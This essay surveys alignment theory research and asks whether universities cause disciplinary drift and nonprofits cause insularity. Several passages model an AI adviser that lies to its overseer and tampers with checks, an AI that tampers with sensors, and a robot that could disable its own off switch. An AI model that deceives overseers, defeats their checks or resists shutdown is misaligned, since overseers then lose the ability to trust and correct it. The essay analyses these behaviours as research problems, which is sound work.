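# Disciplinary drift and insularity: the risks of doing alignment theory in universities and in nonprofits

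## Alignment theory and the two places where it is done

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers intend. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical work on this problem, as distinct from experiments on existing models. Theorists try to define terms such as "agent" and "goal", prove theorems about idealised reasoners, and find conditions under which a very capable system would remain safe. Most of them work in university departments or in nonprofits set up for this purpose, though some work in government, at AI companies or alone. Critics expect universities and nonprofits to damage the work in different ways.

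### One problem in detail

Someone who knows how to calculate the digits of π, but has not had time to work out whether the 87,653rd is a 7, should seemingly give it a probability of about one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016). It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In classical logic, any statement implies a true one. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If the digit is not a 7, a parallel argument makes the probability zero.

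The puzzle matters for AI because a program's output is also a mathematical fact. An engineer who has a system's complete code, or a system about to rewrite its own code, may be unsure what the code will do only because there isn't enough time to work it out. This is called logical uncertainty, and a theory of how a self-modifying system could trust its later versions needs an account of it.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Traders buy and sell these shares while a slow deductive process proves new theorems each day. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the price of "the nth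 digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for ever larger n, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling every such share. To meet the criterion, prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits. The main result is an algorithm that meets the criterion, with proofs that many other desirable properties follow from the criterion.

The result does not clearly belong to any one academic department. It draws on earlier work by a statistician (I. J. Good, in 1950), a philosopher (Ian Hacking, in 1967), logicians, and computer scientists who study prediction. Its criterion is a weaker form of an old requirement from the foundations of probability, that a rational person's beliefs should not allow a bookmaker a guaranteed win. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, and that people in the area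 often list properties that a good reasoner should have.

They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, as part of agent foundations, a programme that began there and attempts to formalise reasoning, decision and self-reference for idealised agents. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that the field is neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense, because it studies something in the real world, agents, with almost wholly mathematical methods, and researchers are still working out "what mathematical objects are the right ones". *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a forum post from later that year, took the discussion under Altair's piece as a sign that nobody had settled what the field is. In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts from 2026, the pseudonymous Fernand0 offers thoughts on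 what it could be "if it turns out to be something".

Alignment theory is what philosophers of science call a pre-paradigmatic field, one with no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. Much depends on who chooses the problems, who pays for the work and who checks the results, because researchers have no shared textbook to guide them.

### University departments

Academics are formally free to choose their own problems, but a young theorist depends on members of an existing discipline at each step. A supervisor has to accept the thesis topic, and examiners have to pass the thesis. A hiring committee in philosophy, mathematics or computer science then compares the candidate's publications with those of people who work on the discipline's ordinary questions. Tenure, which comes late in an academic career, reduces this dependence.

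Universities pay salaries, largely for teaching, and research money comes from public agencies and private donors. US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Donors who worry about advanced AI provide some of the missing money, both inside and outside universities.

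Journals in philosophy and mathematics, and conferences in machine learning, have papers checked by specialist referees, who usually have no tie to the authors and can reject the work. The check is slow and uneven. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewing is also unpaid, and many referees are overworked. So many hand their reviews to chatbots that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice in its statement on publication ethics. Many researchers in the field now read important papers as preprints, before any referee has reviewed them.

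The best-known university centre for alignment is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Its theorists are known for work on assistance games, mathematical models in which an AI assistant is uncertain what a person wants and must learn it from the person's behaviour.

### Nonprofits

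In a nonprofit, the mission comes first, and the leaders decide which problems serve it. MIRI is the oldest case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. From 2013, its main research programme was agent foundations.

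MIRI's later history shows how quickly leaders can change course. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained in that month's newsletter that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or making it a separate group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. A university could hardly end a line of research among tenured staff in this way.

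The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a smaller nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. ARC describes its current work as theoretical research on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. Christiano left ARC for a US government post and returned as executive director in 2026.

Most of the money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. Universities are among the recipients. When MIRI sought donations in 2025, a commenter asked why a rational funder should choose it over other organisations, and an employee replied that the agent foundations team had been "a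 slam dunk at the time". Donors can withhold money after an answer like that, but few of them can check a proof.

At nonprofits, colleagues and readers of two websites check the research. LessWrong is a public forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement concerned with clear thinking, and many alignment researchers publish there first. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot, and an author needs "significant trust" from existing members to join. The site's advice is to earn that trust by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough by itself. Discussion on both sites is fast and often detailed, which suits people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Neither forum requires outside approval before a result is posted. Some nonprofit researchers also submit papers to journals and conferences.

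### How much theory there is, and where

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, is the fullest recent count. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and lists nine research agendas under "Theory".

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time staff | Researchers or bodies listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Mathematical accounts of agency, optimisation and concepts | No estimate | Abram Demski, Alex Altair, Sam Eisenstat |
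| Tiling agents | Conditions under which a self-modifying system keeps its goals | 1–10 | Abram Demski |
| High-actuation spaces | Ways to infer an AI's goals whatever hardware it runs on | 1–10 | Sahil K, Matt Farr |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of neural networks that predict extreme behaviour | 1–10 | ARC's theorists |
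| Behaviour alignment theory | Theorems on power-seeking and on shutdown | 1–10 | Elliott Thornley, Michael K. Cohen |
| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to an AI that accepts correction | 1–10 | Jeremy Gillen |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of concepts that different minds can share | 1–10 | John Wentworth, Fernando Rosas |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 | Vanessa Kosoy |

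The eight estimates in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* add up to between 14 and 73 people. The same review gives 50 to 100 for sparse coding, a single technique for reading the internals of language models. The total may be too high, because one person can appear under several agendas, as Demski does, or too low, because agent foundations has no figure at all. Each entry is based on about two hours of work and only public information, and the review says it mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. A reader from one organisation reported that its entry listed papers that do not exist. The numbers probably support nothing more precise than "dozens of people rather than hundreds", and even that leaves out academics who prove relevant theorems without calling them alignment.

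University researchers do appear in the lists. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, co-wrote a paper on a conjecture of ARC's, and the Berkeley cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser contributed work on hidden backdoors in machine learning models. The review has a separate entry for the game theory of several interacting AIs, an area with about ten full-time staff, and it includes Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. Since MIRI's team dispersed, though, independent researchers and very small groups, such as Altair's Dovetail, have done much of the work in agent foundations. Their work doesn't strictly belong to either universities or nonprofits, and they still publish largely on the forums.

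ARC's agenda is the clearest example of theory that starts from present-day systems. Suppose a neural network would do something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A test on a million inputs would almost certainly miss it. ARC's researchers want to calculate such a probability from the network's structure rather than by testing. Jacob Hilton of ARC set out their working conjecture in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. It holds that for anything random sampling can estimate, some method that uses this structure can estimate it at least as well. For now they are working on simple networks with random weights.

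### Technical quality and relevance

A piece of theory can be judged on its technical quality (whether the result is correct, new and hard to obtain) and, separately, on its relevance (whether the result, if correct, would help make advanced AI safe). A competent logician can judge technical quality without an opinion about AI, but judging relevance requires a view of what future systems will be like, and no discipline has settled authority on that.

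*Logical Induction* shows that high-quality theory can have uncertain relevance to alignment. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a later paper that discusses the method, calls it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". Garrabrant and colleagues were cautious about its relevance, calling their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and its good properties hold only in the long run or in the limit. If it helps with alignment, it will be through the concepts it supplies. MIRI's leaders made a similar distinction in 2024, when the MIRI newsletter announcing the team's departure praised its "stellar work" and gave time as the reason for the parting.

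People can dispute a theory's relevance without questioning its proofs, and a referee's report on the proofs would not settle such a dispute. Under Altair's post on *Agent foundations*, a commenter who described himself as an outsider objected that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that people remember the exceptions. If we can learn nothing about human beings or current AI models from a theory of agents, he asked, why expect it to fit the first dangerous system? Another reader answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that Turing machines and information theory began with reasoning from first principles. The first commenter replied that such theories became established only after people had tested them against observation.

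Relevance also differs from the chance of success, since a project that will probably fail can be highly relevant and one that is sure to produce a publication can be irrelevant. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant, yet he is convinced that success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He was recruiting staff in the same post, so his estimates deserve some caution, but they are consistent with each other.

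The worry about university departments is disciplinary drift, in which a discipline's rewards gradually change the problem people study until the work matters less to alignment. For nonprofits, the worry is insularity, in which competent outsiders do not effectively correct a community's mistakes, so errors in its proofs or its choice of problem can last.

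## The argument that university departments pull theory away from the problem

A critic who claims that disciplinary drift has happened has to show that the work began with an alignment problem and that the problem has since changed. The critic also has to show that the discipline's rewards explain the change, so that the same people would have stayed closer to the original problem if they'd had a secure salary and no referees to please. Finally, the critic has to show that a result on the new problem would do less to make advanced AI safe than a result on the old one.

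Ordinary research habits can look like drift from outside. A theorist who gives an idealised agent unlimited computing power ignores a limit that every real system faces. If she knows what she has left out and can say how the result should carry over, she has simplified the problem, as most of science must. Another theorist may stop studying programs that rewrite their own code because she now expects dangerous systems to be neural networks, which nobody can rewrite so neatly. She has changed her mind about what matters, without pressure from referees. Such a change is hard to tell from drift because people who move to an easier problem under pressure can usually give a reason too.

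Much academic work, such as making an image classifier cope with fog, never had anything to do with alignment and so has not drifted away from it. A department that renames its existing work has not drifted either. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argues for making the subject a respected academic field. A commenter called Steven predicted that if a donor endowed a chair in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the university would probably spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" to the press releases. That would waste the donor's money, but the professors would still be working on the same problems as before.

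### The argument in five premises

Critics of academia usually make the charge in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. A university career depends on publications.
2. Referees and hiring committees judge publications by the standards of their discipline, and reward novelty and difficulty.
3. The central problems of alignment do badly by those standards, because they are vague, may yield nothing for years, and have no agreed test of success.
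4. Researchers therefore choose problems that will do better, or reshape an alignment problem until it does.
5. The reshaped problem lacks the features that made the original one important.

If all five are true, theory done in departments will tend to become less relevant, even when everyone involved is sincere. The weaker version of the argument is that the rewards favor less relevant work on average and that most researchers adapt to them to some extent. This is much harder to dismiss than the strong version, which holds that nobody can do relevant theory in a department and keep a career there, because a handful of counterexamples would refute the strong version.

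### One problem over three papers

A university department could pull theory away from the problem without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose an untenured computer scientist begins by asking how people can keep an AI adviser honest if it is more capable than they are and can tamper with the evidence they use to check it.

For her first paper, she needs a model simple enough to solve. The adviser gains G from an undetected lie and loses L from one that the overseer catches. The overseer checks each report with probability p, and a check always reveals the truth. A lie is then worth (1 − p)G − pL to the adviser on average, so the adviser has no reason to lie when p is at least G/(G + L). If G is 1 and L is 9, checking one report in ten is enough. She mentions tampering under future work. A workshop accepts the paper, though a referee remarks that the main result is one line of algebra.

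She needs a harder theorem to publish in a better venue. In her second paper, the adviser makes many reports and gains more from falsifying some than others, while the overseer has time for only a few checks. She proves the best way to distribute the checks. Game theorists have long studied inspectors with limited time, so referees can see what is new. But the overseer in this model has to know how much the adviser would gain from each lie, and the original question was about an adviser that understands more than its overseer.

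The referees ask what happens if the overseer does not know these gains. Her third paper gives an algorithm that learns them from the adviser's behaviour over T rounds. She proves that the overseer's total loss grows no faster than the square root of T, and that no algorithm can do better. The proof assumes that the adviser reacts only to the current risk of discovery and never plans ahead. It would not hold for an adviser that behaved well for a year so that the overseer would check less often. The paper wins a prize. Its introduction still begins by discussing AI systems more capable than people.

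The third paper is correct, new and difficult, but its value for alignment depends on what happens when the adviser can tamper with the checks. If the adviser can make a check come out clean with probability q, the overseer catches a lie with probability p(1 − q). To deter lying, this probability must be at least G/(G + L), which is 10% with the same stakes as before. If the adviser can defeat 95% of checks, the overseer will catch at most 5% of its lies, even by checking every report. If it can defeat all of them, no penalty is large enough, and finding the best way to spread the checks doesn't help.

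The first paper left out tampering too, and that omission could have been a good simplification. The paper's inequality still holds if p(1 − q) replaces p, and a second paper could have asked which checks are hardest to tamper with. That question is less tidy and has less literature, so the author had a professional reason to pursue a different one.

### What the critics say

A commenter called Simon, replying to the same post about the role of academia, objected that academics have to publish, so they concentrate on what they can do with current machine learning systems and "goodhart on some subproblems that don't take that long to solve". The verb comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Here the measure is a solved subproblem, which was meant to indicate progress on the core difficulties.

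In *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective of AI alignment, Richard Ngo accepts the norm that rigorous proofs or concrete tests should settle disputes, but argues that academics have turned it into a demand that people develop their ideas in paper-sized pieces and defend each one separately. He points out that Newton, Adam Smith and Darwin worked out their ideas in books and letters. He thinks the need to "publish or perish" now produces "strong streetlight effects", as in machine learning theory, where people long favoured unrealistically simple settings because it was easier to prove things about them. Ngo now works on agent foundations, and admits that readers could see him as promoting his own line of work.

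John Wentworth, the theorist behind the natural abstractions agenda, opens *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem from December 2024, with an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He believes it has taken over most of the field.

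Wentworth explains this partly by selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and leaves for AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field ends up full of people like Bob, even though neither of them reshapes a problem.

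He adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that sensor tampering would make some failures undetectable, which would defeat the usual method of trying things and fixing what goes wrong. She briefly wonders whether one could do without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, and if someone argues her out of that justification, she will find another.

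Wentworth assumes that streetlighting has won and says he is not trying to convince people who doubt it. He also admits that he is speculating about what other researchers think, and that his selection model would apply even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. Several readers disputed the details. One thought the contrast between Alice and Bob was badly overconfident, because the known theoretical objections do not rule out debate as an approach, and because people often abandon an approach at the first apparent obstacle. Another doubted that researchers flinch from the hard problems, since pointing out a new difficulty earns respect in this field. A reader who had seen it happen replied that people used to say openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends.

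The postmortem gives critics of universities only limited support. Wentworth's newcomers have computer science degrees, but they work outside university departments, on short grants or in training programmes. He mostly blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs. (A commenter with figures from MATS, one of the main training programmes, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.) He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and he says that nothing replaces years of technical study. Most people get that training at a university. His account gives some support to the idea that easy, visible results win out wherever relevance is hard to judge, but it gives no reason to think that this happens more in a department than in a nonprofit funded one grant at a time. He would also like the new recruits to form a community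 mostly separate from the existing field, which might stop streetlighting but lead to insularity.

### How well the premises hold

Publications matter to academics without tenure and to junior researchers elsewhere. One commenter on Wentworth's postmortem thought that one good paper is worth having as proof of competence, but that almost all junior alignment researchers chase papers for longer than they should. The commenter had found short grants a particular problem because they require visible progress, and gave a PhD as an example of stable funding that lets people learn things properly first. So a doctoral student may be freer than an independent researcher to spend a year on something vague, at least until the student needs a job.

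Departments are distinctive in that people outside alignment decide what counts as good work. Their taste for novelty may mislead them. Another commenter recalled that many researchers looked down on making AI models larger because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked the paper on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which related a model's performance to its size, when it came out. These are one participant's memories, and they concern experimental work. The commenter also said it was unclear at the time whether GPT-2 was a step towards general AI or an amusement. If so, alignment specialists might have done no better than the referees.

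Only some central alignment problems do badly by academic standards. Steven drew up a wish-list of research projects in AGI safety, and he thought some clearly suited academia and others were a terrible fit. Academics have also produced theory of the kind now associated with agent foundations. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), by the forum user technicalities, lists AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, from 2000, and Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement, from 2003. One reader of that post expected progress on fundamental mathematical and philosophical questions to come by luck, from people with academic freedom who happen to know the right things.

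A problem that stays vague for a decade is harder to work on in a university. A reader of Wentworth's postmortem observed that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions, which a candidate for an academic job cannot do. But another reader pointed out that no funder can easily tell whom to support if good work stays hard for outsiders to judge for years.

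The third premise also assumes that somebody knows which problems are central, and theorists disagree about this. One commenter on the postmortem noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth links to are all different, and that Paul Christiano of ARC once wrote down 27 points on which he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's list. The commenter argued that most people therefore have the problem wrong. Someone who stubbornly refuses to change direction may spend a career on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach, and the commenter guessed that this had done about as much harm as streetlighting. If that is right, a change of problem is not even weak evidence of drift until one has examined the reasons for it.

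Whether researchers adapt their problems to please referees is an empirical question, and the critics offer mostly recollections and plausible stories. None of them follows a group of theorists from paper to paper to see what they dropped and why. The remedy would also depend on whether people who stay with hard problems are leaving (selection) or researchers' tastes are changing (reshaping). Longer funding would help in the first case, but it would do less for someone who has already spent ten years learning to prefer the version of a question that wins prizes.

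### Whether easier subproblems help

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, that the reshaped problem has lost what mattered. *The role of academia in AI Safety* largely argues against this premise. Its author accepts that academia is bureaucratic, slow and prone to poor peer review, but argues that publishing forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and gives them feedback on whether the solutions work. The author warns that researchers who wait for the right paradigm before they do this risk "building castles in the air", and that the lack of well-defined problems may also keep some excellent researchers out of the field.

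When Simon raised Goodharting, the post's author conceded that some would happen but replied that, with a little of it, the field would still be closer to the optimum than it was then, "unable to measure much progress". Breakthroughs come to people who understand a problem in detail. The author cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as someone who made his breakthroughs in an academic manner.

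This is a good description of how mature sciences advance, but it may not apply to a pre-paradigmatic one. A commenter called Lukas agreed that simplified problems would be immensely valuable, but suspected that whoever could simplify alignment without losing the point might already have solved the hardest part. He added that if the simplified version is too watered down, it will mislead people into thinking the real problem is easier than it is. Steven answered more bluntly that nobody wants the field to be pre-paradigmatic, and that deciding to publish more won't create a paradigm.

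Another participant proposed that the alignment community state the problems precisely and academics solve them. The precedent was ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures that gave computer vision researchers a common test, and AlexNet, the neural network whose success on that test in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom. Steven was not convinced that academics have an advantage even on well-defined problems. He said that research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks had been well defined for at least two years, and that companies had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The author replied that most of the important advances in the wider field of explaining models' outputs, such as the SHAP and LIME methods, came from universities.

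When a reader accused him of rejecting partial progress, Wentworth suggested judging a piece of work by whether it is general enough to stay relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem. Solving the rest will change several things in ways that nobody can now predict. The invented papers about the dishonest adviser illustrate how this criterion could work. The inequality in the first paper still holds, with a small correction, when tampering is reintroduced. The learning algorithm in the third relies on the adviser never planning ahead, which nobody expects of the systems that cause the worry. The criterion is easy to apply to these papers because the original question was explicit, but it is much harder to apply to a theory of agency whose eventual use is a guess.

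One reader said that he had always sympathised with the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because he at least has a chance of finding them if they are there. That is a fair defence of someone who doesn't know where to look, and alignment theorists mostly don't. It is a weaker defence of a university department, because referees would reward work on tractable problems even if everyone agreed that the solution lay elsewhere.

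### How much academics contribute after a discount

Academia is so much larger than the alignment community that its contribution could be substantial even if most of its work is irrelevant. An estimate by technicalities, then a PhD student, starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Far fewer people worked explicitly on the safety of advanced AI. Ninety-four people had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of whom worked on safety full-time, and a review of research published in 2019 covered about 110.

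Only some academic work is relevant, and technicalities broke the relevant share down as follows:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims at greater capabilities, and S is the share that aims at the safety of present systems. CS is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that overlaps with the long-term problem. A further 80% discount makes a unit of relevant academic work count for a fifth of a unit of work aimed directly at AGI.

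With invented values of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.65%, or about 550 of 84,000 people. After the discount, they count as about 110 dedicated researchers, as many as the 2019 review covered. So academia could match the dedicated community if about one AI academic in 150 did relevant work.

The result depends heavily on the discount, which readers of the post disagreed with. One reader was unsure how much to deduct for Goodharting, or for working on a relevant topic without having AI risk in mind, and wrote that the deduction might be 10% but that 98% would not be too surprising.

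| Discount | Source of the figure | Relevant academics needed to match 110 dedicated researchers | Share of 84,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reader's low figure | about 120 | 0.15% |
| 80% | technicalities | 550 | 0.65% |
| 98% | Reader's high figure | 5,500 | 6.5% |

A commenter called Buck thought the post had about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions, but guessed that the dedicated community did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value. That would make all the academics together equivalent to about 47 dedicated researchers, and if 550 of them did relevant work, the discount would be about 91%. He reasoned that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems.

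The track record does not settle the matter. Buck counted nine academic contributions in the post, spread over two decades. In the same post, technicalities conceded that two pieces of work by the dedicated community, both from the 2019 review, seemed more significant than any of the nine. Buck thought this fitted badly with the claim of comparable output. technicalities replied that the nine were only the ones that came to mind. Another reader suggested separating work that improves AI research in general from work on the alignment problem itself. General improvements help at first, but help less and less with a hard problem that the wider field is not trying to solve.

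The number of dedicated researchers has since grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts technical safety research at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022, and Longterm Wiki's summary of the same analysis gives 600 for 2025. Academia would need 3,000 relevant researchers to match 600 at a discount of 80%. That is 3.6% of the old total of 84,000, though the number of academics in AI has presumably risen too. technicalities later wrote of the estimate that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

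The argument is a sound reply to people who think that almost nobody outside the alignment community does useful work. It is less relevant to drift, because most of the academics in the estimate never set out to work on alignment. The estimate also doesn't compare universities with nonprofits. technicalities thought that perhaps a third of dedicated safety work took place at universities, and counted that work, including CHAI's, as dedicated rather than academic.

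The discount can still be used to estimate roughly how much drift reduces a theorist's contribution to alignment. A theorist who begins with an alignment problem and ends with an ordinary problem of her discipline has moved from the dedicated group to the academic one. If the right discount is 80%, it takes five people like her to contribute as much as one who stayed with the problem. At 98%, it takes fifty. These figures apply only if her new problem is still relevant. SL appears in both halves of the formula, and technicalities acknowledged that if research on present systems had no bearing on the long-term problem, the contribution would be close to zero however many academics there were.

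## Examples cited for drift in universities

The best-documented complaint that academics have spent years on the wrong version of a problem is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning model err. Assistance games and the closure of an Oxford institute are less obvious candidates for drift, and one philosopher's work on the shutdown problem looks like a counterexample.

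### Adversarial examples and tiny perturbations

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that people could see no difference. The network then gave them different labels. Researchers turned this surprise into a standard problem. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and L a measure of how badly the classifier does. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes

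L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, provided that ‖δ‖ₚ < ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the maximum size allowed. In one common version, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A defence is good if the classifier still gets most images right after the worst change within the limit.

Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors had intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which had Goodfellow as one of its five authors, it did not. They found well over fifty papers that used the standard rules, many of which claimed to improve security, but when they looked for a real product whose attacker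 would need a change that nobody could notice, they couldn't find one. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, and a spammer writes the message from scratch. The norm is also a poor guide to what people notice, since moving a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change by the standard measures.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then known for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the rules it was designed for. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit perfectly readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. Many other defences made the classifier worse on ordinary images, so an attacker who changed nothing and waited for a mistake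 would have done better against the defended model than against the original.

Goodfellow dissented on two points in the same paper. He thought work on small perturbations was useful basic research when it explained how deep networks succeed or fail, and that it might matter for security later. He also thought the number of errors was usually the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker benefits most from errors that are easy to find and repeat.

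Researchers were still arguing about the programme in 2025 and 2026. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They still recommend more formal, well-defined subproblems to researchers who want scientific understanding, because a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones. They also note that resistance to small changes was always necessary for robustness but never sufficient. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the slow progress on "misaligned research objectives", especially the pursuit of benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, and also recommend simplifying the problems.

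Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that such proofs may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate does not show that the answer is correct, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one. Theorists still study small perturbations, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

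So the programme moved away from security, or at least claimed a connection with security that it had not justified. Some evidence suggests that professional rewards contributed. Cullen and colleagues say that academics' tools are poorly suited to questions about how an organisation would use a certificate, and that publishing conventions favour better scores over useful comparisons between methods. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) sorted 1,162 papers on AI security into attacks and defences. Security conferences and journals published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers (2.1 to 1), while AI venues published 332 and 297 (1.12 to 1). This is consistent with the idea that a venue's selection preferences affect what researchers produce, but researchers who write attack papers may just prefer to send them to security conferences.

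Whether this was drift away from *alignment* is much less clear. Szegedy's result began as an observation about neural networks, and the security claims came later. The work also took place outside universities, since Goodfellow and three of his four co-authors on the 2018 critique worked at Google Brain. If rewards distorted the problem, they came largely from machine learning conferences, where company researchers also want recognition.

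In 2021 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors adapted alignment concerns for academics in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a survey of research problems that includes adversarial robustness. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that they avoided the term "AGI" and kept existential risks implicit because research concerned only with AGI is "a nonstarter" for most academics. He later presented many of the same problems, with a few additions, to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum who did care about existential risk. The overlap suggests that Hendrycks and his co-authors changed their wording more than their choice of problems, though the survey may have encouraged academic readers to take up the parts they already liked.

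### Assistance games and the off switch

Assistance games are a useful test case for drift, although critics do not seem to have cited them as an example. They address a recognised alignment problem, the work on them comes largely from universities, and there is a specific objection to what the mathematics leaves out.

Researchers at Berkeley introduced the original model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. In it, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Because the robot is trying to maximise a reward it doesn't fully know, it has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals by observing behaviour, but in the cooperative version the person can choose actions in order to teach the robot.

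*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applied the idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. When considering an action, the robot can go ahead without letting a person intervene, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it does 15 worth of damage. Suppose also that the person knows which is true and always decides correctly.

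| Robot's choice | If the action is good (70%) | If the action is harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best, because the person will stop the action only when it is harmful. This gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone without a separate rule to obey. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 7 − 11.5e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below about 39%.

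The robot's uncertainty is essential. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, waiting could be no better than acting, and would be worse if the person ever made mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirmed that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and that this also holds when the person's rationality is limited.

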